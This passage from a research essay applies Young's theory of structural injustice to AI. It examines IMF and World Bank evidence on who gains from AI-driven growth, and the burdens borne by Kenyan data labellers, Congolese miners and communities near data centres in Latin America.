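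The evidence is harder to collect too. Researchers could test the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with the health of Black and white patients in the same records, but no such set of records covers everyone AI affects. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) used a questionnaire to document data workers' conditions across several companies and countries, because industry secrecy had hidden them. Such a survey can show what the work is like, but not what the workers would otherwise be doing. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), which examines cases in Argentina and Madagascar, argues that local suppliers are often too weak to claim much of the value they help create, and that AI work can even draw resources away from other sectors. To show that this leaves a country worse off, researchers would also need to know what those sectors would have produced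 with those resources.

### Work that takes the global step

Critics objected to global inequality in AI before anyone connected the objection to Young. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) argued, without using her framework, that including more people from poor countries in AI would not be enough unless they also gained power. They cited a count of 62 AI laboratories belonging to four American technology companies. Of these laboratories, 68 per cent were outside the United States and only four were in Africa, while 68 per cent of the staff were inside the United States. They also contrasted the roughly $8 a day that workers at the labelling company Samasource earned with the $19 million that the company made in 2019. These figures don't show the workers' share, which depends on how many workers there were and on the company's other costs.

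In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) draws on Young to class the outsourcing of data work to low-income countries as exploitation, because the workers bear the mental strain of labelling violent or hateful material while others benefit from the cleaner and more capable systems that result. Most of his argument, however, concerns how automated systems classify and govern people.

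Young's idea of domination also supports people's claim to a say in how AI is governed. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) object to defending democratic control only because it produces better systems, since experts would then be entitled to decide alone whenever they could do better. Drawing on Young, they argue that people should help govern an AI system to the extent that it shapes their actions. Taken literally, this principle applies across national borders, so a teacher in Malawi whose lessons depend on an American company's chatbot would have a claim to a say in its governance, even though she has no vote in the United States.

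The fullest application to supply chains is Sharma's master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (2025). Sharma overlooks Naudts's remarks on data work when she says that earlier work based on Young dealt only with harms from algorithms. She argues that mining, data work and biased software belong in one analysis because they arise from the same structure. Using McKeown's types, she classes the harms of mining for AI as avoidable, since years of reporting have made them foreseeable. She classes labour exploitation as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain arrangements they profit from.

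The fact that companies profit from low wages is not enough to justify the label "deliberate", because a firm may benefit from low pay without having done anything to keep it low. McKeown's argument about sweatshops relied on evidence that clothing companies lobbied governments, and the same charge against AI companies would need evidence of comparable conduct. Sharma also aims to assign responsibility for harms, so her classification cannot show how those harms compare with what poor people gain from AI.

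### Benchmarks and languages

Young's account can also apply to how developers test AI. Developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring method. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the competition for high scores involves four of Young's five forms of oppression.

Branford and Kraft find exploitation where many researchers work to improve scores on benchmark tests while a few rich laboratories influence which tests matter and turn the improvements into products and prestige. Marginalisation affects researchers who cannot afford the computing power to compete, or who work on languages missing from the prominent tests. Others can take part but have no power to change the terms, and ordinary users have to trust scores they cannot check. Branford and Kraft also find cultural imperialism in tests that Western institutions write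 and others treat as neutral. Kraft and two co-authors had earlier analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places.

Branford and Kraft's argument about languages connects benchmarks to the global poor. Collecting and checking data costs money, and if the main tests are in English, a company has less reason to pay for data in a less widely used language because that data will not raise its score. Speakers of that language may then get a worse system, even though nobody intended to exclude them. Branford and Kraft infer this effect from developers' incentives and do not measure how much those speakers lose.

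They call the injustice avoidable because the harms are now foreseeable and the most influential laboratories could change how the field judges progress. They hold this view even though no single organisation created the race for high scores and they assume that most researchers want good tests.

Branford and Kraft's account fits neglected language communities better than it fits AI researchers. Young used "powerlessness" to describe workers who take orders and get little respect, and she contrasted them with professionals. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that researchers resemble those professionals. A researcher whose work goes unnoticed may have a fair complaint about her field, but that alone doesn't show that she lacks the means to develop her abilities.

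### Does the term cover too much?

Writers have applied Young's ideas to hospital software, bank loans, mines and leaderboards. Himmelreich and Lim accept that people use "structural injustice" very widely, including for police brutality and pay gaps. They report that sceptics dismiss the theory as "causally free-flowing conjectures". If almost any disadvantage counts as a structural injustice, calling the global distribution of AI's benefits and burdens one adds little to calling it bad.

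Lin and Chen's version is especially open to this criticism. They suggest widening Young's definition to cover other undeserved burdens, such as exploitation and alienation. One of their examples of a wrong that goes beyond the distribution of resources is a health-tracking app that couldn't record periods. The omission was careless and may have suggested to women that their health mattered less. But on Young's definition, someone would still have to show that it was part of a process that threatened women with domination or deprivation.

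Himmelreich and Lim reply that structural explanations are common in the social sciences. This answers the complaint about vague causes, since researchers can check whether distance from a hospital reduces spending, but it does not show that the concept is narrow enough to be useful.

A better reply is that a concept can cover many cases and still exclude many others. "Infection" covers both a cold and cholera, but not a broken leg. Young's definition likewise excludes some cases in which AI is involved and someone loses. It excludes a data company that refuses to pay the wages it owes, because that is an ordinary wrong with a clear culprit. It excludes a government that uses facial recognition to track down its critics, because Young treated deliberate repression separately. It also excludes a well-paid programmer who loses one contract to AI and easily finds another.

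This reply works only for writers who keep to Young's conditions, and it leaves open how serious each injustice is. McKeown's types help to identify who could remedy an injustice, but they do not rank injustices by harm. Branford and Kraft call the injustice in benchmarking avoidable, and Sharma uses the same word for the harms of mining. The same type could therefore cover both a laboratory that cannot afford to compete for high scores and a village whose river a mine has polluted. To decide which injustice is more serious, one has to find out what the laboratory and the village have each lost.

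## Who gains from AI-driven growth?

Applying Young's definition to AI requires evidence about the winners as well as the losers. Much of the evidence about the winners comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy. In October 2026 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1 per cent for that year. According to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth, compared with 54 countries as of April. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported computer chips and other AI equipment.

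### An AI boom and an energy shock at once

These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, because a war in the Middle East was raising energy prices at the same time. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41 per cent more than in 2025. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies. New shipping routes, extra production and stored oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

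The number of countries accounting for world growth can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to AI, since a country whose economy shrinks adds nothing to that growth. Between July and October the IMF cut its growth forecast for Saudi Arabia by 5 percentage points, to a contraction of 3.3 per cent. It expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by 10 per cent or more.

The count also shows little about how poor people fare, because large economies dominate it. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), puts low-income countries' share of world output at 1.5 per cent. Even if all those countries grew by 6 per cent in a year, they would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to world growth.

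The import figure shows who buys AI equipment, not who profits from it. When an American company orders chips from Taiwan, the Taiwanese seller gets the money.

Comparing forecasts with results gives better evidence of AI's effect. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points (Axios, *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*, 2026). South Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5 per cent, against a forecast of 1.8 per cent, even though it depends on energy from the Middle East. Demand for AI hardware is the obvious explanation.

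The rest of the world fell 0.3 points short of its forecasts, but the war could explain that. The IMF considers energy importers with little connection to the technology industry to be in the worst position, and many low-income countries are among them. These countries have fallen behind South Korea, but they may be little or no worse off than they would have been with the same war and no AI boom.

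### Selling chips and building data centres

Hardware exporters have already gained from AI. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 per cent of the net trade in AI computing hardware, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), and the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026. Some other winners are middle-income countries. The IMF raised its forecasts for hardware suppliers including Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

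Export figures do not measure how the money is distributed within these countries. The IMF attributes the rise in AI hardware trade to higher prices rather than larger volumes. If a factory sells the same number of chips at twice the price, it needs no extra workers, and the extra revenue goes first to its owners. Employees may later share in it through bonuses, and the government through taxes. A poor family in rural Thailand benefits only if some of the money reaches it in one of these ways or through local spending. Income that depends on high prices can also disappear quickly, and the IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3 per cent in 2027.

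Spending on data centres goes to builders, equipment makers, landowners and power companies. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) forecasts that AI will raise growth in the near term mainly through such investment, especially in advanced economies. The United States and China have built 57 per cent of new data centres since 2024. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity in mid-2025. People there can still use AI that runs on computers abroad, so this figure measures their lack of investment better than their lack of access.

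Economic statistics count a data centre as output when it is built, even if it later stands half empty. The builders have been paid by then, but the investors still have to find enough customers.

### Shares and profits

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so the owners of an AI company can gain long before it makes a profit. An early investor who sells turns the gain into cash, and the buyer takes on the risk that the profits never come.

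OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, shows how far expectations can exceed profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so on that measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Its customers and suppliers were already benefiting, while its shareholders had a claim on possible future profits.

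Some of the industry's revenue also comes from its own investors. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, describes circular deals in which hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing capacity from them. If a hyperscaler invests $1 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the hyperscaler's computing capacity, the hyperscaler can report $1 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for an AI product. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, worries that disappointing revenue could bring down share prices across these closely connected companies.

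If the expected profits arrive, a few companies may take most of them. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an IMF workshop, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn that the advantages of owning large amounts of data and computing power can produce "winner-take-most" markets. Someone who lives on less than $3 a day is very unlikely to own shares in these companies. She could benefit indirectly if a government taxed the profits and spent the money on services she uses, but the companies and their main shareholders usually pay their taxes outside her country.

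### Productivity gains and the IMF's model

In most forecasts, the largest gains come from productivity, or how much people produce with the labour and equipment they have. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. The World Bank cites estimates ranging from 0.07 to about 1 point a year, mostly from research on the United States. So far, the IMF sees large gains in studies of particular tasks but only modest effects in economy-wide data.

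Cerutti and colleagues used an IMF model of the world economy to estimate how different groups of countries would share these gains. The model divides the world into regions, each with its own households, companies, government and central bank. The researchers raised each region's productivity in the model and simulated how the change would spread through investment, prices and trade.

Each region's estimated productivity rise is the product of three numbers. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can obtain AI technology freely and 0.5 if restrictions halve the benefit.

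For example, suppose a rich country has an exposure of 0.6 and a preparedness of 0.8, which multiply to 0.48. A poor country with an exposure of 0.3 and a preparedness of 0.4 scores 0.12, a quarter as much. If AI raises productivity in the rich country by 4 per cent, the formula implies a rise of 1 per cent in the poor country, or half a per cent if its access is limited.

Cerutti and colleagues also had to choose an overall size for the gains, which economists disagree widely about. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, because he thinks it will profitably take over only 4.6 per cent of tasks and save 27 per cent of labour costs in them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume that it will take over 30 per cent of tasks and save 40 per cent of labour costs in them, and arrive at 6.8 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues used a low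 case of 1.5 per cent and a high case of 4.3 per cent for the United States. With free access to AI everywhere, their model gives the following results.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
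| Emerging economies in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Every region gains, but the gap between rich and poor countries widens. In the high case, if incomes rise in line with output, an average income of $80,000 in a rich country rises by $4,320, while an average income of $1,000 in a poor country rises by $27. The ratio between the two incomes grows from 80 to about 82.

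Cerutti and colleagues modelled restricted access to AI by halving the productivity gains of low-income and most emerging economies. This made the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The simulation's ranking of regions follows largely from its assumptions. Productivity gains in the simulation depend on exposure and preparedness, so poor countries with low scores on both are bound to receive smaller initial gains. The simulation estimates the size of the gap and how trade and investment alter it, but it does not independently test whether low scores hold a country back. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, uses data from 56 economies and 16 industries and also points to larger short-run gains in advanced economies.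 That study relies partly on preparedness too, so it provides only limited confirmation.

The model also leaves out foreign ownership, unemployment and how gains are divided within each country, all of which matter to the global poor. For example, an American company may send home the profits it earns in Kenya, so Kenyan output could rise by more than Kenyans' income. The model was published in April 2025, and AI has become far more capable since then, so even the high case may be too low.

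Poor countries might do better than the model suggests if AI makes it easier to learn and adapt new methods. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that this ability matters more than access to AI. They found that poorer countries had narrowed gaps in schooling and equipment more readily than gaps in productivity. They estimate from past patterns that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years to leave it if its population's education and skills are below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they are above it. AI could shorten that time by making technical help cheaper, but it could also widen the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and already capable companies.

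### Workers, owners and professionals

A country's income can grow while workers' share of it falls. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. AI raises output to $110, and the workers' share falls from 60 to 57 per cent. Workers now receive $62.70, a gain of 4.5 per cent, while owners receive $47.30, a gain of about 18 per cent. If the workers' share fell to 52 per cent, they would receive $57.20, less than they did before the economy grew.

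Labour's share of world income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Chatbots cannot have caused that decline, since ChatGPT was released only in late 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI may move more income from workers to shareholders. The earlier decline shows only that such a shift is possible. Georgieva adds that lower labour income could reduce tax revenue. That would leave governments with less money to help people who lose work.

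Early evidence suggests that the gains from AI are also uneven among workers. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, analysed records of how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI products and estimated that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Their index of how concentrated this value is in a few occupations averages between 0.4 and 0.5 in high-income countries. It is close to 1 in developing countries, where nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals.

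The estimate measures the monetary value of saved time but does not show who benefits from it. If an accountant in Nairobi finishes a report in half the time, she may go home early, her employer may give her more work, or her client may pay less. The data also come from one company's products, so people who use only a rival's free chatbot do not appear in them.

Other forecasts are more favourable to low-paid workers. Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* reports a World Trade Organization estimate that the wage gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers could shrink by 3 to 4 per cent as AI takes over tasks in better-paid jobs. Wages rise in all groups under the same forecast. This does not contradict the warnings about labour's share of income, because the gap between accountants and cleaners could shrink even if both fall further behind the owners of AI companies.

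### Higher prices for fuel and food

Growth in rich countries can also impose costs on people who receive none of its benefits. In an October speech, Georgieva said that AI was raising demand for energy and pushing up the prices of fuel, fertiliser and food, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). This is plausible because many power stations burn natural gas, which manufacturers also use to make nitrogen fertiliser. If data centres need more electricity, power companies may buy more gas, which makes fertiliser more expensive and can reduce harvests or raise food prices. Poor families in cities would suffer most, because they spend much of their income on food and grow little of it.

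The evidence for the size of this effect is weak. Fortune's report of the speech gives no estimate of how much AI has added to any of these prices, and the war is a much more obvious cause. When European gas prices rose by about half in July 2026, the World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026) attributed the rise to low stocks, geopolitical worries and the weather. It mentioned higher electricity demand, but linked it to weather rather than data centres. Georgieva cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses now. Demand on that scale could affect fuel prices, but the forecast does not show that data centres have already made bread more expensive in Malawi.

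### Losses from a fall in AI shares

Poor countries could also suffer if the boom ends badly. Hyperscalers have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and their share of new bonds issued by financially sound companies has risen from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Investors around the world also own shares in American technology companies, and Georgieva warns that in a severe case "the losses could spread around the world".

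Shareholders and the countries that sell hardware would bear the losses first. On 13 October 2026, during a sell-off of AI shares across Asia, South Korea's main share index fell as much as 7 per cent before closing 5.5 per cent lower. Most of the world's poorest people own no shares, and their countries sell few chips, so neither kind of loss would do them much direct harm.

A collapse in AI shares is more likely to reach the global poor through government borrowing. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a summary of the IMF's October outlook, describes how general market stress can lead investors to move their money into safer assets, which puts pressure on emerging economies' currencies and makes their governments pay more to borrow. The IMF discusses a broad fall in asset prices and doesn't tie it to AI, but a collapse in AI shares could set off the same reaction.

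We know more about how such a shock would spread than about how likely it is. Georgieva presents it as a severe scenario and gives no probability. The effect on a country would depend on how much it needs to borrow from private investors. A government that had to refinance $1 billion of debt at an interest rate 3 percentage points higher would pay an extra $30 million a year, even if its country had gained nothing from the boom.

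## What burdens does making AI place on people in poor countries?

Making AI directly burdens people in poor countries who label data, mine minerals, live beside data centres or take apart old electronics. Researchers know most about the labellers, but much of the evidence about them concerns a single contractor, Sama in Kenya.

### From the developer to the data worker

Driverless car makers need people to outline pedestrians in thousands of street scenes, and chatbot makers need people to rate answers and mark violent or hateful text so that the chatbot learns to avoid it. These companies seldom hire the workers themselves. SOMO's *Kenya* describes how technology companies pass such work to intermediaries, including outsourcing firms and crowdwork platforms that hand out small tasks online.

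Workers in poor countries can receive only a small share of what AI companies pay for their labour. According to documents that CBS News reviewed, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, an American company with offices in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers received between $1.50 and $2 before tax, or 12 to 16 per cent of that price. The rest also had to cover managers, offices and equipment, so it was not all profit.

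This work became a scandal in 2023, when TIME reported that Kenyans had earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing text to help train ChatGPT. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, they had no professional safeguards. Entry-level pay at Sama, their employer, has risen little since then, if at all. In August 2025 its lowest salary in Kenya was about $238 a month, or $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week.

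### Pay compared with local wages

Wages are best judged by local standards, because an hourly rate that sounds shockingly low in California may be good in Nairobi. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers, confirmed that Sama paid its workers reliably and above the legal minimum, but found that its lowest salaries were below independent estimates of a living wage, which is the income a family needs for a basic but decent life.

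One such estimate, from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025), assumes a rural family of five with 1.74 earners. Living in Nairobi probably costs more. The legal minimum comes from WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026), and the official average for employees comes from Kwama's *Kenyan Salary Per Employee Hits Record Low in 5 Years* (2025). The other figures in the table come from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers.

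| Monthly amount in Kenya | Kenyan shillings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National minimum wage until the end of April 2026 | 16,114 | WageIndicator |
| National minimum wage from May 2026 | 18,047 | WageIndicator |
| Average earnings of the women surveyed, 2026 | 21,850 | WageIndicator |
| Average earnings of the men surveyed, 2026 | 26,107 | WageIndicator |
| Sama's lowest salary, August 2025 | 30,805 | Fairwork |
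| Living wage in rural Kericho, 2025 | 34,604 | Global Living Wage Coalition |
| Average employee's earnings, adjusted for inflation, 2024 | about 55,450 | Kwama |

In a statement included in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama said that its teams received "living wages and full benefits". But Fairwork found that Sama's living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants, and food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama has also said that it paid four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press (2026). Its lowest salary in 2025 was less than twice the national minimum, although the company may have been describing average pay or an earlier year.

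Platform workers can earn far less. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator about a platform that offered $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. A worker who took one second per task would earn $1.08 an hour, and one who took five seconds would earn 22 cents. Platform workers also pay for their own electricity and internet connection. The women surveyed did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. None of them, and only two in ten of the men, earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of their living and working costs.

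The survey's respondents were volunteers who answered during a wave of layoffs, so their average may not be typical. Most had a university degree, which made them better educated than most of the global poor, and many earned more than a labourer on the minimum wage. Their main complaint is that data work pays educated people too little to save or plan, in an industry that has made others very rich, not that the work has made them destitute.

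### Short contracts and time on the bench

A data worker's income also depends on getting the next contract. Fairwork found that Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Between projects, it could place workers "on the bench", where they waited without wages or benefits for a possible renewal. Sama paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ended without renewal. Staff on fixed-term contracts had paid leave and private health insurance, but casual workers did not.

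Workers with insecure jobs find it harder to object to other working conditions. Workers told Fairwork that they did unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal and feared losing their next contract if they complained. One said that management answered requests for better pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama had adopted a policy allowing staff to join a union, but the company recognised no independent workers' body, and managers ran the meetings where staff could raise concerns.

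In 2023 Fairwork first gave Sama zero out of ten, then raised the score to five after the company promised 24 changes. In 2025 the score fell to three, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of those promises. Sama made or promised 22 further changes during the second audit, including pay for compulsory meetings and a ban on night shifts for five months after maternity leave.

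The lower score does not prove that conditions worsened, because Fairwork became stricter about promises that had not yet changed anything, and it withholds a point whenever it lacks evidence. Sama refused it access to the Kenyan and Ugandan offices and would not approve a survey of all staff, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media. Those workers may have been unusually dissatisfied, but the bench and the lack of permanent contracts were company practices that existed whether or not the sample was representative.

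### Psychological harm

The most serious complaints come from people who view disturbing material for work. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi said they watched videos of children being molested and women being killed, for hours at a time and without enough counselling. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the Data Labelers Association's secretary general, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for an AI labelling company. He then worked a second job writing the messages that supposed AI companions sent. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that the work left him unable to have sex with his wife.

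Clinical evidence supports such accounts. Booth (2024), in the Guardian's *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD*, reported on medical assessments made for a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting illness that can follow terrible experiences. The diagnoses show that many moderators became seriously ill, but not how common the illness is among moderators in general, because people who believe a job has harmed them are more likely to sue.

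Interviews have the same limitation, since they don't compare workers with similar people in other jobs. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) drew on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines and reported PTSD, dependence on drugs or alcohol, and punishment for speaking out. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an Equidem survey, which also had no comparison group, in which 76 workers reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. One worker can report several incidents, so the number of workers harmed may be lower than 60.

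Much of this harm comes from social media rather than AI. The moderators mainly removed posts from Facebook, and they would have seen the same videos if chatbots had never been invented. Labelling street scenes carries no comparable risk, though six in ten of the workers in WageIndicator's survey called their work mentally exhausting. AI work does carry this risk in jobs such as Asia's and the earlier ChatGPT project, where developers needed people to read or watch disturbing material so that a system could recognise it.

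Technology companies say they protect these workers. Meta told the Associated Press that its contractors must pay more than the industry standard in their markets and provide trained support on site. Scale AI, another large supplier of labelled data, told AFP (2025) that it offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. These services may help, but workers still handle the same material on the same short contracts.

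### Lawsuits, unions and the end of Sama

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya in 2022. Nearly 200 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had not employed them. In June 2023 a judge found that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers. Meta also lost an appeal over whether Kenyan courts could hear the case, as Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported.

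The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation and have not yet had a full hearing. In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director and several people who had given evidence for Sama to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court also refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's revised claim. The companies are accused of forced labour, human trafficking and unlawful dismissal, but no court has decided whether this is true.

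Workers have also organised. More than 150 moderators founded a union in May 2023, and the Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members by June 2026. Its leaders say recent campaigning led CloudFactory, another contractor, to improve its terms by offering contracts of three or six months on new projects.

Sama is now closing. It stopped moderating content in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta. In February 2026, some of its workers said they had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, and about two months later Meta ended the contract, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). This timing does not prove retaliation. Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Perrigo (2026) revealed in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told creditors in November it was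 liquidating, and blamed lawsuits.

The loss of Meta's contract is at least as plausible a cause of these closures as legal action, though defenders of outsourcing can cite them as evidence that legal action leads to job losses in poor countries. Meta could have ended the contract even if Sama's workers had not complained. Edwin Mwaura, a labeller for eight years, told WageIndicator that his experience was worth little to other employers. He objected to the terms of the work, but stressed that technology companies were "providing us with work". The liquidation also matters to the moderators because a failed contractor may have little money to compensate them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November for compensation, investigations and stricter rules for outsourcing firms.

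Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for violations of workers' rights. Thirty-five technology workers challenged it in court. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, they say that the president promised to change the law to protect the outsourcing firm Sama from lawsuits, and that a leading politician confirmed that companies had threatened to withdraw their investments. If they are right, the companies put pressure on lawmakers as well as accepting the low labour standards they found. McKeown relied on this kind of conduct when she called the injustice of sweatshops deliberate.

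Workers in rich countries have similar complaints but often more protection. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported that the main unions had negotiated a redundancy package, while a smaller union sued to cancel the layoffs. A Sama worker whose contract expired had no severance pay and no recognised union to negotiate for her.

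Nobody has a reliable count of data workers worldwide. Sama had more than 3,000 in Kenya before the layoffs, and the Data Labelers Association says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers is far too broad because it includes designers, programmers and translators.

### Minerals

Computer chips consist mostly of silicon, but AI hardware also needs copper for power cables, tin for solder, gold for contacts, and tantalum for capacitors, the small parts that steady an electric current. Some power equipment uses gallium. Hard drives and cooling fans contain rare earth magnets, and some backup batteries contain cobalt.

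The worst documented harms come from cobalt and tantalum mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Amnesty International's *This Is What We Die For* (2016) estimated that 110,000 to 150,000 people dug cobalt by hand in the south of the country, often without dust masks and in tunnels that could collapse. It cited a United Nations estimate that about 40,000 children worked in southern Congo's mines. Children told Amnesty they worked up to 12 hours a day for one or two dollars.

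Tantalum comes from an ore called coltan, which has helped to pay for a war in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The M23 rebel group seized the mining town of Rubaya in 2024. United Nations investigators reported that year that M23 was collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan trade there. People who live nearby suffer from the fighting even if they have never worked in a mine.

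Only a small part of this can reasonably be attributed to AI. Makers of batteries for cars, phones and laptops use far more cobalt than data centres do. Tantalum capacitors go into phones, cars and medical devices as well as servers, so AI's share is hard to separate. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) has better figures for some other minerals. It estimated that data centres in 2030 would need copper and silicon equal to about 2 per cent of world demand at the time of the report, rare earths equal to just over 3 per cent, and gallium equal to about 11 per cent.

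These percentages cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments, so AI's own share is smaller. But companies have built data centres faster since the agency made its estimate, so the figures could be too low. The highest percentage is for gallium, nearly all of which comes from China, so we can learn little from that figure about miners in the poorest countries.

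If 100,000 people work in a copper district and AI uses 2 per cent of the copper, AI's proportional share is the work of 2,000 people and 2 per cent of the accidents and pollution. This calculation can understate AI's effect when supply is tight. A small rise in demand may then raise prices sharply and draw many new diggers into dangerous pits, though higher prices may also raise what they earn.

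In return, the diggers receive cash, often in places with little other paid work. This is a benefit compared with having no income, so a sudden boycott could hurt them. Families who live beside a polluted river may receive nothing.

### Data centres, water and electricity

Many data centres use water for cooling. The best-known disputes over this in Latin America concern Google. In 2023 Uruguay had its worst drought in 74 years, and the authorities in Montevideo were adding salty estuary water to the public supply. *'It's pillage'* (Livingstone 2023), in the Guardian, reported that a data centre Google planned near the capital would use 7.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. The environment ministry released the figure only after a researcher, Daniel Pena, took legal action.

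The data centre had not been built, so it did not cause the shortage. Google later submitted a smaller design that cools its machines with air instead of water. Air cooling generally needs more electricity, so it shifts part of the burden from the water supply to the grid. The site is in a free-trade zone, where Uruguay exempts companies from most taxes, and data centres employ far fewer people once built than during construction. Local residents may therefore receive little in return.

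In Chile, too, local opposition led Google to switch to a design that uses less water. In 2024 an environmental court partly revoked its permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the groundwater. Google then said it would restart its application with air cooling.

Neither project was only for AI, since the same buildings can serve search engines and email. The World Bank also classifies both countries as high-income. A salty water supply is hardest on people who cannot afford bottled water, but these cases are better evidence of unequal burdens within fairly prosperous countries than of burdens on the global poor.

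Electricity could become the larger issue in countries with frequent power cuts. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the International Energy Agency. If a new centre gets a guaranteed supply while the surrounding district does not, residents have power for fewer hours. But they may gain if the owner pays for extra power stations that also serve the district.

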